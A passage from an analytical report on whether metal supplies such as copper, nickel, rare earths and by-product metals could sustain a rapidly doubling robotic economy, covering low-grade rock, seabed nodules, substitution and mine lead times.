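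Goeller and Weinberg's case is weakest on timing when applied to a robotic industrial expansion. They described a change over generations, while an economy that doubled every year would use up known copper deposits in a few years. Their case is much stronger on quantity. The top kilometre of crust under ten percent of ice-free land contains about 1.4 × 10^15 tonnes of iron, some 16,000 times present reserves, and twice as much aluminium.

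### What scarce metals from common rock would cost

Researchers have estimated the cost of mining ordinary rock mainly to value ore deposits. If future generations have to mine ordinary rock, their extra cost is one measure of what people lose by using up rich ore today. Steen and Borg (2002) took this approach in *An estimation of the cost of sustainable production of metal concentrates* and found large cost increases for copper, cadmium, manganese and other metals.

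In a Swedish method for valuing environmental damage, Bengt Steen priced copper from average rock at about 208 euros per kilogram, iron at about 1 euro and aluminium at less than half a euro. Copper now sells for around $10 per kilogram, so copper from average rock would cost roughly twenty times as much.

Skinner's energy figures imply a much higher cost. Even with heat at $5 per gigajoule, which is cheap by present standards, the energy to extract a kilogram of copper from average rock would cost about $1,000. Steen's price allows only about 6 euros to dig up, grind and dissolve each tonne of rock, which seems too low unless sales of other metals cover much of the cost. These estimates can't narrow the price of copper from average rock much further than 20 to 100 times today's copper price.

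*Producing metals from common rocks* (Palacios, Abadias and colleagues, 2019) used a computer model of a processing plant to estimate the energy needed to extract gold from "Thanatia", an imaginary Earth where every ore deposit has been dispersed into the crust. Earlier estimates had mostly extended statistical trends in energy use down to very low grades. *Beyond a tonnage perspective for the assessment of mineral resources* (Palacios Encalada, 2019) repeated the modelling for iron, copper and gold, and found values that differed from the earlier ones by orders of magnitude. The new value for copper was about ten times higher. The modelled plants rely on grinding and flotation, so if Skinner was right about where the copper sits, even the higher value is probably too low.

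The drop from ore to common rock would be most extreme for gold. Australian miners worked ore with 37 grams of gold per tonne in 1859 and now work ore with about 2 grams, which is still 1,300 times richer than common rock. Today's copper ore is only about 180 times richer. A reader of Binder's post objected that producing today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy.

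The numbers roughly support this. Mines produce about 3,300 tonnes of gold a year, and extracting that much from average rock would require 2.2 trillion tonnes of it. Mining and processing that rock at $50 per tonne would cost $110 trillion, close to the world's yearly output of about $120 trillion. The same rock would contain more than enough silver. Steen's method gives only about 5 trillion euros for both metals, but that implies spending less than 2 euros per tonne of rock on gold, which would barely cover the electricity for grinding.

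The objection is weaker as an argument about growth. The reader conceded that people would use less gold as its price rose, and most gold goes into jewellery and bars rather than machines. Skinner also lists gold as a metal that often forms its own minerals at concentrations well below 0.1%, because its atoms do not fit easily into other crystals, so machines might extract some of the gold in common rock without dissolving everything else. Still, the calculation shows that an expansion could not rely on common rock to supply every metal in the proportions used today.

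### Seawater and the sea floor

The oceans hold about 1.4 × 10^18 tonnes of water, more than three times the weight of the top kilometre of land. Magnesium makes up 0.13% of seawater, or about 1.8 × 10^15 tonnes, and Dow Chemical produced magnesium metal from seawater in Texas for more than half a century. Lithium is far more dilute, at about 0.17 parts per million, but the oceans still hold about 240 billion tonnes, 1,600 times the resources on land. In Binder's list of materials for a large solar industry, iodine also comes from seawater. The oceans hold at least 90 billion tonnes of it, compared with reserves of 6.3 million tonnes on land.

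Seawater is a much poorer source of copper than of lithium. It contains roughly 0.2 parts per billion of copper, so the oceans hold less than 300 million tonnes, about a third of present reserves. Producing one tonne would require processing five billion tonnes of water. Lifting that water ten metres would take about 490,000 gigajoules, more than twice the estimated energy needed to extract a tonne of copper from common rock. Lifting enough water for a tonne of lithium the same distance would take under 600 gigajoules. Absorbent material left in an ocean current could avoid the pumping, but there would still be very little copper to collect.

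The sea floor has better prospects. Potato-sized lumps called polymetallic nodules lie on the mud in some areas four to six kilometres deep. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a figure of 21 billion tonnes of nodules for the best-studied area, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific. The table compares the metal in these nodules with reserves on land.

| Metal | In Clarion-Clipperton nodules (million tonnes) | Reserves on land (million tonnes) |
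|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 5,950 | 1,700 |
| Nickel | 270 | over 140 |
| Copper | 230 | 980 |
| Cobalt | 50 | 12 |

These nodules would roughly triple the accessible supply of nickel and increase that of cobalt fivefold. They hold only 230 million tonnes of copper, less than a third of what one doubling of the world's capital needs. Other parts of the ocean floor also have nodules, and Stewart's figure of 4.5 billion tonnes of nickel on the sea floor is about seventeen times the amount in this zone. Skinner doubted that the rock beneath would add much. He expected oceanic crust to have fewer ore deposits than the continents because it is young and usually passes a strong heat source only twice, when it forms and when it sinks back into the mantle.

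Vehicles suck nodules off the seabed and a pipe carries them to a ship, so no drilling or blasting is needed. Lifting enough nodules for a tonne of copper from a depth of five kilometres would take only about 2 gigajoules with perfect pumps, and perhaps 10 in practice. Refining would take much more, because the copper is inside manganese oxides rather than in separate grains. On Skinner's figures for such material, producing a tonne of copper from nodules containing 1.1% copper would take about 560 gigajoules, over four times as much as from ordinary ore. That energy would also produce nickel, cobalt and manganese from the same nodules.

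The law may limit nodule mining more than the engineering does. Robots would make it cheaper to work five kilometres underwater, but they would not settle who has the right to mine there. Most countries recognise the authority of the International Seabed Authority, set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, over mining outside national waters. It has issued exploration contracts, but its members had not agreed on rules for commercial mining by the start of 2026, and about 40 countries want a pause or a ban. The United States never joined the convention. In January 2026 its ocean agency, NOAA, completed a rule under a 1980 US law that lets companies apply for exploration and mining rights together, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for an area in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. The Authority maintains that no country can license mining there on its own.

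### Waste rock and land

Mines already produce far more waste than metal. In Skinner's example, an open-pit mine removes 2.5 tonnes of waste rock for each tonne of ore. At today's ore grades, a mine like this moves about 700 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Doubling the amount of copper in use with such mines would mean moving 560 billion tonnes, or about 200 cubic kilometres of solid rock.

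Machines mining common rock would not have to remove waste separately, because the plant would process everything. But doubling the copper stock this way would take about 29 trillion tonnes of rock, or 10,600 cubic kilometres. Pits one kilometre deep would cover an area about the size of Jamaica. Pits 100 metres deep would cover 106,000 square kilometres, roughly as much land as all the world's mines occupy today. The area would double with each further doubling of the copper stock.

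The waste would also not all fit back in the pits, because crushed rock takes up at least 30% more space than solid rock. Even after the pits were refilled, the first doubling would leave over 3,000 cubic kilometres of waste. If the pits were a kilometre deep, this leftover waste would form a plateau about 300 metres high over the mined area.

Waste from common rock would be less likely to produce acid than waste from copper ores, because most granite and basalt contains little sulphur. Copper ores are rich in sulphur, and when their waste meets air and water it can produce acid that carries toxic metals into rivers. But dissolving common rock to free its copper would leave trillions of tonnes of sludge, and the plant would have to recover or neutralise the chemicals in it. Using some of the leftover silicon, aluminium and iron as building material would reduce the waste only slightly, since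 the rock for one tonne of copper contains about 11,000 tonnes of silicon, 2,900 tonnes of aluminium and 1,400 tonnes of iron.

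## Which elements run short first and what could replace them

Ore deposits hold much more of some scarce metals than of others, so which metal limits an expansion first depends on what its machines contain. Binder has worked this out in detail for the electricity supply of a much larger economy.

### The materials in a very large solar system

Binder designed a solar power system that uses as little material as possible. The panel is a plastic film that machines would unroll across the ground and pin down with steel staples. It has two thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that in this design contains lead, iodine and a little caesium. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one absorbs near-infrared. Copper cables carry the current to a converter in the middle of each one-hectare field, and aluminium lines on steel towers carry it from there as far as 1,000 kilometres.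 Iron-air batteries supply power at night. They store energy by turning iron oxide into iron and release it by letting the iron rust again.

The table shows how many millions of tonnes of each material this system would need at four levels of average power. The last column gives reserves divided by the amount needed per watt.

| Element | 18 terawatts | 100 terawatts | 1 petawatt | 6 petawatts | Reserves | Power at which reserves run out |
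|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | at most 0.19 | 60 terawatts |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 terawatts |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | 480 terawatts |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 terawatts |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1.1 petawatts |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | 1.6 petawatts |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3.2 petawatts |
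| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 | 11 petawatts |

The smallest system would roughly match the world's present energy use, and the largest would cover all the land on Earth. A system that started at 18 terawatts would exhaust reserves of caesium and iodine after about two doublings, tin and nickel after nearly five, and copper after six.

Binder names caesium, iodine and tin as the early shortages and expects copper to become a limit only once panels cover most of the land. Copper would last that long only if explorers find most of the 3.5 billion tonnes that USGS counts as undiscovered, because identified resources would run out at 1.7 petawatts. He does not discuss nickel, which is needed almost entirely for the batteries and whose reserves would last barely longer than tin's.

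Tin could run short sooner than the table shows. The table's 12 million tonnes at 1 petawatt matches the amount in the design's tin oxide layers alone, but the lower layer of laboratory-made double-layer perovskite cells usually contains about as many tin atoms as lead atoms. Including that tin would raise the total to roughly 22 million tonnes, and reserves would run out near 270 terawatts.

The two earliest shortages, caesium and iodine, look easier to solve. Caesium reserves are tiny mainly because hardly anyone buys the metal. The upper crust contains more than twice as much caesium as tin, by Rudnick and Gao's figures. Binder also thinks a perovskite without caesium should work, though such crystals have tended to be less stable. Iodine could come from seawater. Lifting enough water ten metres to supply the iodine for 1 petawatt would take about 0.4% of the energy the system produced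 in a year, though separating the iodine would take more.

The table omits aluminium because Binder considers it practically unlimited. But at 1 petawatt the transmission lines alone would need about 2.9 billion tonnes, some 40% of what bauxite reserves would yield. At 6 petawatts they would need about 17 billion tonnes, roughly the yield of all bauxite resources, and producers would have to extract aluminium from clay. Building factories closer to the panels would reduce the aluminium needed in proportion to the distance.

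A much bigger omission is everything that uses the electricity, including robots, chips and factories. The 18-terawatt system contains 16 million tonnes of copper, only 2% of Binder's figure for the copper now in use. If the rest of the economy kept its present designs and grew in step with the power supply, it would need about 44 billion tonnes of copper at 1 petawatt, fifty times as much as the power system. So the table shows how far a redesign could stretch the copper supply in one industry, but the others would need similar redesigns.

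### Lighter equipment that wears out sooner

Binder's film weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Today's silicon panels weigh around 11 kilograms per square metre, most of it glass that protects the cells for 25 years or more. In an economy that doubles every year, half of all panels would be less than a year old, so durability would matter much less. Even if robots replaced the film every year for 25 years, they would use about 2.5 kilograms per square metre, less than a quarter of what one silicon panel weighs.

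Making the film even thinner would save little, because it accounts for only about 4 of the whole system's 49 grams per watt. The batteries weigh about 27 grams and the transmission lines 16, mostly iron and steel. The perovskite layers are also close to their minimum practical thickness. At half a micrometre, each layer absorbs about 99% of the usable light in a single pass. Halving the thickness would let about a tenth of that light through, unless a reflective backing sent it back.

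Every part of Binder's system lasts one year, so keeping a 1-petawatt system running would mean replacing 884 million tonnes of copper annually. If recyclers recovered 95% of it, mines would still have to supply 44 million tonnes a year, nearly twice what they produce now. At the 43% that recyclers achieved in 2020, mines would have to supply about 500 million. The obvious remedy is to keep using the copper when the film is replaced, since a cable with slightly thicker insulation could last many years.

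Nobody has built this system, and Binder developed the design with help from an AI model. The film is the least certain part, because perovskites degrade in moisture, heat and strong light, and no manufacturer has shown that such a thin covering would protect them outdoors for a year. Binder assumes panels convert 25% of sunlight to electricity, the top of the range he expects from mass production. At 22%, the system would need 14% more film and therefore 14% more iodine and tin. The batteries depend on a catalyst of iron, nitrogen and carbon that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. If it failed, the batteries could use simpler catalysts, but they would return about 50% of the stored energy instead of 55%.

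Silicon panels are the proven alternative, and they need no caesium or iodine. Their main drawback is that they take about a year to produce as much energy as their manufacture used. Most have silver contacts, which use about 10 milligrams of silver per watt of peak output. At that rate, world silver reserves of around 640,000 tonnes would support only about 10 terawatts of average power, less than the world already uses. An expansion that copied today's panels would run short of silver before it ran short of any metal in Binder's table. Copper conducts almost as well as silver, but it corrodes more easily and needs a barrier to keep it out of the silicon. The Chinese manufacturer Aiko already sells panels with copper contacts.

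### Wiring, batteries and electrolysers

Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. It conducts 61% as well as copper, so an equivalent aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section. But aluminium has less than a third of copper's density, so the cable weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use it. Binder puts the embodied energy of aluminium at 76 megajoules per kilogram and that of copper at 37, so equivalent cables take about the same energy to make. As copper ores got poorer, aluminium cables would take less energy to make than copper ones.

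Thicker cables need more insulation, and their joints need more care because aluminium forms an oxide layer that does not conduct. The disadvantage is larger in motors and transformers, where the wire must fit around an iron core. Binder estimates that aluminium-wound versions are about 1.3 times as large and heavy for the same output. A reader of his post agreed about the size but thought they were usually lighter. The disadvantage is modest compared with running out of copper. Replacing all the copper in the 1-petawatt system would take about 440 million tonnes of aluminium, only 15% more than the transmission lines already need.

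Nickel and cobalt are harder to avoid in batteries that have to be light. Iron-phosphate batteries contain neither, but they typically store a fifth to a third less energy per kilogram than nickel-rich ones. That would matter little for a robot that can recharge often, but it would be a serious drawback for an aircraft.

For overnight electricity storage, lithium would run out before nickel or cobalt. Binder's design has about twelve hours of storage. At 1 petawatt, that much lithium-ion storage would need about 1.2 billion tonnes of lithium, eight times the world's resources on land. Iron-air batteries contain no lithium and only about 22 grams of nickel per kilowatt-hour, compared with several hundred grams in a nickel-rich lithium-ion cell. But they return only 55% of the energy put into them, while lithium-ion batteries return 85% to 90%, so each unit delivered at night takes about 60%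 more generation.

Even these small amounts of nickel add up to 259 million tonnes at 1 petawatt, more than the reserves on land. The nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone hold about that much. Industry could also do without most of the batteries by running only in daylight, but factories would then stand idle at night, and long power lines would need about 2.5 times as much aluminium to carry all the power during the day.

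Iridium would be the most severe shortage among the platinum-group metals. Polymer-membrane electrolysers, a common type of machine for making hydrogen by splitting water, need about 400 kilograms of iridium per gigawatt. Mines produce only 7 to 8 tonnes a year, enough for about 19 gigawatts, so a terawatt would take more than fifty years of production. Alkaline electrolysers need no platinum-group metals, but they are bulkier and would increase demand for nickel, which is usually used in their electrodes.

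Much of today's platinum, palladium and rhodium goes into catalytic converters, which an electric fleet would not need. Binder's batteries also use an iron catalyst where engineers often choose platinum, though no one has yet shown that the iron version lasts.

### Robots and their magnets

In *The next commodity battleground*, an analysis for CRU, Nikolic estimates that factories could make 400 million humanoid robots a year by 2050. The table multiplies that output by the study's estimates of the metal in each robot.

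| Material | In one robot (kilograms) | In 400 million robots (million tonnes) | World output now (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 17–25 | 6.8–10 | 74 |
| Copper | 4–8 | 1.6–3.2 | 23 |
| Rare earths | 1–2 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.39 (as oxides) |

The robots would take up to a seventh of present aluminium and copper output, but at least as much rare earth as all mines now produce. On Nikolic's figures, ten billion robots would contain 40 to 80 million tonnes of copper, or two to three and a half years of mining. Adamas Intelligence, a research firm, estimates that ten billion robots of 60 kilograms each would need 600 million tonnes of material, and compares this with yearly production of less than 30 million tonnes for six important materials, including copper and lithium. This comparison makes demand look more alarming because it counts the robots' whole weight, much of which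 is aluminium, steel and plastic, which are not among the six.

Robots need rare earths for the magnets in their strong, compact motors. Each robot may have 30 or more of these motors, according to S&P Global. The magnets are usually made of neodymium, iron and boron, with some praseodymium. Manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium so that the magnets keep their strength when hot. Published estimates range from 2 to 4.5 kilograms of magnet per robot, according to Alden's *The robot boom has a magnet problem*. Argus Media reports an industry figure of 3.5 to 4 kilograms.

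Alden calculates that a robot contains 0.57 to 1.3 kilograms of neodymium and praseodymium and 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium. The dysprosium figure is uncertain because robot makers do not disclose how heat-resistant their magnets are. It also assumes that the makers have halved the dysprosium by concentrating it at the edges of the crystal grains, where it is most effective. At the middle of these ranges, 400 million robots would need about four times the neodymium and praseodymium sold in 2024 and, after adjusting for terbium's greater strength, about five times the dysprosium and terbium.

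Rare earth reserves give a rough idea of the long-term supply of dysprosium. In 2024, dysprosium sales were about 0.7% of the weight of all rare earths mined. If reserves contain the same share, they hold around 590,000 tonnes of dysprosium, enough for roughly ten billion robots. The 100 trillion robots in Davidson and Hadshar's illustration would need ten thousand times as much.

Producers cannot mine dysprosium by itself, because the rare earths are so chemically similar that they occur together. Their proportions in the ore differ from those buyers want, which is known as the balance problem. At the Mountain Pass mine in California, according to Metal Tech News (2023), lanthanum and cerium make up more than 80% of the rare earths. Neodymium and praseodymium make up about 16% but provide roughly 80% of the value.

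Dysprosium's share of the rare earths in an ore varies widely. *Advances in Dysprosium Recovery from Secondary Sources* gives it as 1.8% to 7.5% in the clays of southern China and 0.01% to 0.22% in monazite and bastnäsite, the main ores elsewhere. Producing a tonne of dysprosium therefore requires mining 13 to 56 tonnes of mixed rare earths from clay, or at least 450 tonnes from the other ores. Supplying the dysprosium for 400 million robots from clay would require mining 0.3 to 1.3 million tonnes of rare earths a year. Supplying their neodymium and praseodymium from ore like that at Mountain Pass would require 2.3 million tonnes, six times present world output.

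Binder argues that a robotic economy could mine enough ore to get the dysprosium it needed, then store or throw away the surplus of other rare earths. He estimates that it would have to process 50 to 100 times the weight of dysprosium it wanted. The price of dysprosium supports his argument. At the $454 per kilogram that *Advances in Dysprosium Recovery from Secondary Sources* gives for the oxide, a robot contains about $30 worth. If the price rose tenfold because nobody wanted the other rare earths, a $30,000 robot would cost less than 1% more. The balance problem, though serious for a mining company that has to sell what it produces, would matter much less in an economy whose main goal was building robots.

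Designers could also use different motors. Ferrite magnets, made mostly of iron oxide, store about a tenth as much magnetic energy as neodymium ones, but Alden reports that motors designed around them need to be only about 30% heavier for the same torque. The extra weight would probably be acceptable in most joints, though not in small ones such as fingers. Motors without permanent magnets are another option, but they use current even when a joint is holding still, which drains the battery and creates heat. They suit vehicles better, and by Alden's figures about a third of battery-electric cars already have motors without rare-earth magnets. Higher gear ratios also let a smaller motor and magnet do the same work.

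Today's dysprosium shortages are mostly political. China tightened its export controls on dysprosium and terbium in April 2025, according to USGS's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026). Skillings, a mining trade publication, reports that Japan imported about 13 tonnes of dysprosium in the first half of 2026, 82% less than in the same period of 2024. Robot factories outside China could therefore run short of dysprosium long before the deposits were exhausted.

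### Metals that come only with other metals

Many other metals in modern electronics are also by-products. *By-product metals are technologically essential but have problematic supply* (Nassar, Graedel and Harper, 2015) found that 38 of the 62 metals it examined came mostly from mining something else. Indium, which makes display screens conduct, occurs at only a few parts per million in zinc ore, so few companies would open a zinc mine to get it even if its price rose sharply.

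*Materials, energy, water, and emissions nexus impacts on the future contribution* uses 2016 production data to calculate how much of each by-product accompanies its main metal. Each tonne of zinc came with about 51 grams of indium and 7 grams of germanium, and each tonne of copper with 20 grams of tellurium. At that ratio, each extra gram of germanium would require producing more than 140 kilograms of zinc.

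If every industry grew at the same rate, the supply of by-products would grow along with that of the main metals. Shortages could arise if the mix of metals changed. Replacing copper with aluminium, for example, would reduce the supply of selenium and tellurium, which come almost entirely from copper ores. It would also make more gallium available, because gallium comes mainly from refining bauxite.

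FP Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Critical Minerals Crunch* (2025) projects that AI will raise demand for gallium by 85% and for germanium by 37% by 2033. AI processors are made of silicon, although the report describes them as containing gallium arsenide. Gallium matters more in the equipment that supplies their power and in the lasers that link them. Germanium is used in the optical fibres for those links.

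Both increases are small compared with a single doubling of the economy, and refiners could recover much more gallium than they do now. Bauxite contains roughly 50 grams of gallium per tonne, so the 440 million tonnes mined each year hold about 22,000 tonnes. Refiners recover well under a tenth of that. If they recovered half, they could increase gallium supply more than tenfold without mining more bauxite. Germanium is harder to judge. Ore and coal ash hold more than producers now extract, but the amount recovered per tonne of zinc has historically fallen.

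Recycling currently supplies little of these metals. Nassar and colleagues identified 18, including germanium, terbium and dysprosium, that are produced mainly as by-products, come from very few countries and have recycling rates below 1%. A phone or motor contains so little of each that recovering it is rarely profitable. Cheap robot labour could make recovery profitable more often, but as with copper, scrap could supply only a small part of what a fast-growing economy needed.

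Gold would be less of a problem in electronics than its rarity suggests, because people already own about 216,000 tonnes of it, mostly as jewellery and bars. Electronics and other technology use around 300 tonnes a year. Even if that use doubled every year, the existing gold would last about nine years, provided its owners would sell. Chipmakers have also replaced many of the gold wires in chip packages with copper ones, which are cheaper but corrode more easily and are harder to bond.

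### How good a substitute has to be

The best-known evidence against easy substitution comes from Graedel, Harper and colleagues (2013), in *On the materials basis of modern society*. They identified the main uses of 62 metals in 2008, covering at least 80% of each metal's consumption by weight. For each use, they searched the technical literature and interviewed materials scientists and product designers to find the best substitute, then rated its performance as exemplary, good, adequate or poor.

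The ratings of tungsten's substitutes vary by use. Half of all tungsten goes into very hard carbides for cutting and mining tools, for which the best substitute, boron nitride, is rated only adequate. These tools would matter a great deal to an expansion that consisted largely of machine shops and mines. Substitutes containing molybdenum are rated good for lamp filaments, tool steels and turbine parts.

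None of the 62 metals had exemplary substitutes in all its main uses. For a dozen, the substitutes were inadequate or did not seem to exist. Copper, chromium, manganese and lead also had no good substitutes for their main uses. For many rare earths and platinum-group metals, the best substitute was another metal from the same group, which would probably run short at the same time.

These ratings measure how much performance a product would lose, not whether a somewhat worse product would still be worth making. Copper has no good substitute by this standard, but an economy with aluminium wiring would mainly have thicker cables and larger motors. The ratings also capture little of what engineers could do by redesigning the whole machine. If motors made up a third of a robot's weight, switching to ferrite magnets would make the robot only about 10% heavier, plus a little more for the extra strength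 needed to move that weight.

Substitution is harder in parts that must withstand great heat, wear or corrosion. *Solutions for Critical Raw Materials under Extreme Conditions* reviews the use of cobalt, tungsten, chromium, niobium and magnesium in such parts. It concludes that some of these elements have no substitute in a few extreme applications but can be replaced in less demanding ones. Without chromium, for example, stainless steel would resist corrosion less well than it does now. Engineers can use less chromium by adding silicon or aluminium, or by coating a cheaper steel. A chemical plant might still need the full amount, but a robot's frame could be made of painted steel.

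An expansion could also avoid some of the extreme conditions that require scarce metals. Rhenium, which is among the hardest metals to substitute, goes mainly into turbine blades that have to stay strong at very high temperatures. An economy that ran on solar power would need far fewer turbines.

Shortages have led to new materials before. Graedel and colleagues note that when a civil war in Zaire cut cobalt supplies in the 1970s, researchers at General Motors and elsewhere developed strong magnets without cobalt. General Electric later developed turbine alloys with little or no rhenium. The magnet work took about five years, which would be five doublings in a fast expansion, though AI might shorten the search. The new magnets used neodymium, and robots now depend on rare earths because of them.

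How common a substitute's elements are in the crust therefore matters for an economy that keeps doubling. *Solutions of Critical Raw Materials Issues Regarding Iron-Based Alloys* treats niobium and titanium as awkward replacements for tungsten and vanadium in tool steel because all four are on lists of critical materials. Those lists mostly reflect current demand and the risk of interrupted supply. Titanium is common enough in the crust to support many more doublings, but niobium is far scarcer.

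## How fast mines and refineries could be opened

Metal must be mined and refined before factories can use it, so the supply in any one year depends on the number and size of working mines and refineries, not on how much ore is left. Doubling all the world's equipment in a year using present designs could take 35 times today's annual copper output, so new copper mines would have to open far faster than they ever have.

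### Why a mine takes sixteen years

The usual measure is lead time, the time from the discovery of a deposit to the start of production. S&P Global publishes the most widely quoted figures. Crux Investor, a website for mining investors, divides S&P's average of 16.3 years into three stages.

| Stage | Average length (years) |
|---|---|
| Exploration and studies | 12.3 |
| From the feasibility study to the start of construction | 1.7 |
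| Construction | 2.3 |

A feasibility study is the detailed engineering and cost plan that investors use to decide whether to build. Permits and finance have no separate rows because companies pursue them alongside the other work. Crux Investor particularly blames delays after the feasibility study, but by its own figures that stage takes only about a tenth of the total time.

The twelve years of exploration and studies include idle time. S&P Global found that nickel mines had the longest lead times, partly because companies discovered several of the deposits in the 1980s and 1990s, when nickel was cheap and money to develop them was probably hard to raise. Companies spent much of the lead time for those deposits waiting for a better price.

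Lead times seem to be getting longer, though some comparisons exaggerate the change. Manalo (2025), in *From 6 years to 18 years*, found that mines opened between 2020 and 2024 took an average of 17.8 years, nearly three times as long as mines opened in the 1990s. Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, reports 14 years for 203 operating mines and nearly 30 years, "five times" the 1990s figure, for 29 projects that have not yet opened. But the 2026 study includes only deposits discovered since 1990, so any mine in it that opened in the 1990s took at most about nine years. The figure for unopened projects is biased upward, because any that had gone smoothly would already be operating. Crux Investor's figures for later periods are better evidence of a slowdown, rising from 12.7 years for mines opened in 2005–2009 to 17.9 years for those opened in 2020–2023.

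Lead times also differ greatly between countries. S&P Global (2024) gives averages of almost 29 years for the United States and 34 for Zambia, including some projects that have not opened. The Deep Dive, reporting on the same study, lists Australia at 20 years and Congo at 10 to 15. Zambia and Congo share a copper belt, so geology is unlikely to explain most of the gap between them. Politics, law and the history of investment probably matter more. National averages can be based on only a few mines, however.

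### What robots could and could not speed up

Robots could drill exploration holes around the clock, and AI could probably turn the results into engineering plans in days instead of years. Mines might also become easier to finance. Investors hesitate partly because metal prices could fall before a mine repays its cost, and this would worry them less if demand were doubling every year.

Permission is harder to speed up. Better machines might reduce the damage a mine does, but people could still refuse to accept it. The Resolution copper deposit in Arizona lies beneath land that Native American tribes consider sacred. According to Manalo, the project cleared its biggest federal hurdle in March 2026, but it still needs state permits and could face more lawsuits. It may not open until the mid-2030s, about forty years after the deposit was discovered. Ecuador revoked the environmental licence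 of the Loma Larga gold project four months after granting it, because residents protested that the mine would threaten their water.

Some physical steps would also remain slow. A crew sinking a shaft typically advances two or three metres a day, so reaching ore one kilometre down takes about a year. Robots could work without breaks, but only a few machines fit at the bottom of a shaft. Acid takes months to dissolve the copper in a heap of ore. Even a mine with roads, power and a processing plant already in place can take years to recover from an accident. A mudflow struck the Grasberg copper mine in Indonesia in September 2025, and it is not expected to recover fully until 2028, according to *Acid test* (2026), a mining.com article.

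If robots could build a mine overnight but nothing else changed, the average lead time would still be 14 years. With today's construction methods, the lead time would fall to 2.3 years if governments approved mines immediately and companies built only on deposits they had already studied.

Mining companies already use automation and report modest gains from it. Rio Tinto estimated that each of its driverless trucks in Western Australia worked about 700 hours more in 2016 than a truck with a driver, and cut loading and hauling costs by about 15%. BHP has reported drilling about 25% faster with automated rigs. These are company figures, and independent measurements are scarce. Even if Rio Tinto's estimate is accurate, 700 extra hours is only about an eighth more work per truck, and an economy that doubled every year would grow by that much in about two months.

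The evidence for AI-guided exploration is weaker still. The best-known success of this approach is KoBold Metals' work at Mingomba in Zambia, where drilling confirmed a large, rich copper deposit. Earlier owners had already found the deposit, so the project is better evidence that AI can help map deposits than that it can discover them. The International Energy Agency's (IEA's) *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that exploration spending fell by 10% in 2025. Venture capital for mining increasingly goes to AI, but discoveries have not yet picked up. By the IEA's count, only 5% of the copper deposits found in the past 35 years were found in the last decade. That count probably exaggerates the decline, because explorers often need years of drilling to recognise a major deposit.

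### Today's bottlenecks

Canadian Mining Journal's *Global copper surplus to more than triple by 2027* (2026) reports that the International Copper Study Group expects a surplus of 368,000 tonnes of refined copper in 2027. The IEA expects mined supply to fall about 25% short of requirements in 2035. Both forecasts can be right, because the Study Group compares refinery output with demand over the next year or so, while the IEA compares demand in 2035 with output from the mines that companies operate or have announced.

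For the same year, BloombergNEF expects a deficit of only 8% of consumption, according to Canadian Mining Journal. The IEA's own estimate was 30% a year earlier, before projects in Congo and Zambia advanced. These gaps are useful for estimating how many more mines companies need to plan, but not for forecasting how much copper the world will lack. The Study Group expects mine output to grow by 1.3% in 2026, as much as an economy that doubled every year would grow in a week, and by 3.1% in 2027.

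Mines also depend on outside supplies. More than 15% of mined copper comes from leaching, which needs sulphuric acid. *Acid test* reports that the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz in February 2026 blocked the route for about half of the world's seaborne sulphur, the raw material for the acid. China then banned acid exports from May. Some copper producers had only 30 to 60 days of sulphur or acid left. In a fast expansion, the supply of every such input would have to double along with the mines.

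Research on AI data centres points to bottlenecks further along the supply chain than mining. *Mineral demand from AI data centers* (Amoah, Brown and colleagues, 2026) models demand for 20 materials through 2035. Copper makes up 82% to 83% of the total weight, and power grids take 64% of that copper, according to Metal Radar's *Theme of the Day*. In the model, the main risk is in processing certain materials into the forms that industry needs, not in mining enough of them. Amoah and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that power equipment and processing constrain AI more than the minerals in its chips do. Wood Mackenzie, a research company, similarly estimates that the power system behind a data centre needs three to four times as much metal as the centre itself, according to The Northern Miner's *The metals AI data centres need most aren't inside them*.

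*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that backlogs already last several years for transformers, high-voltage circuit breakers and the special steel in transformer cores. Most of that time is spent waiting in a queue. Binder estimates that a factory needs only about three months to make a large transformer. Robots could shorten the wait by building more factories, which would be easier than getting a mining permit.

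### Refining and export controls

For copper, mines are currently a tighter limit than smelters. Mining companies normally pay smelters a fee to process their concentrate. The IEA reports that the benchmark fee fell to zero in 2026 because Chinese companies had built smelters faster than anyone opened mines to supply them. China's share of world smelting capacity rose from about 15% in 2005 to 50% in 2025.

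Outside China, planned rare earth mines could produce more than planned refineries could process. According to the IEA, the announced mines could produce nearly 50,000 tonnes a year by 2035, but the refineries could separate less than 40,000 tonnes, and planned plants for metals, alloys and magnets could use only about 18,000.

For the main energy minerals, the largest refining country supplied an average of 70% of the world's refined output in 2025. That country is Indonesia for nickel and China for most of the others. Refineries elsewhere cost between 20% and more than 150% more to build, and about 50% more to run. Expertise is also concentrated. Only one company outside China supplies equipment for the process that puts dysprosium at the edges of a magnet's crystal grains, and its equipment reportedly costs more than ten times as much as the Chinese version. AI engineers might work out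 such processes quickly, but patents could still restrict their use.

When production is concentrated in a few countries, their governments can interrupt supply. After China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, some carmakers had to cut or temporarily stop production. China announced broader controls that October but then paused them. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the pause now lasts until 10 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January, though exporters still need licences. Other countries have imposed controls too, and Congo's export quota on cobalt widened the IEA's projected shortfall for 2035 from just over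 15% to more than 25%.

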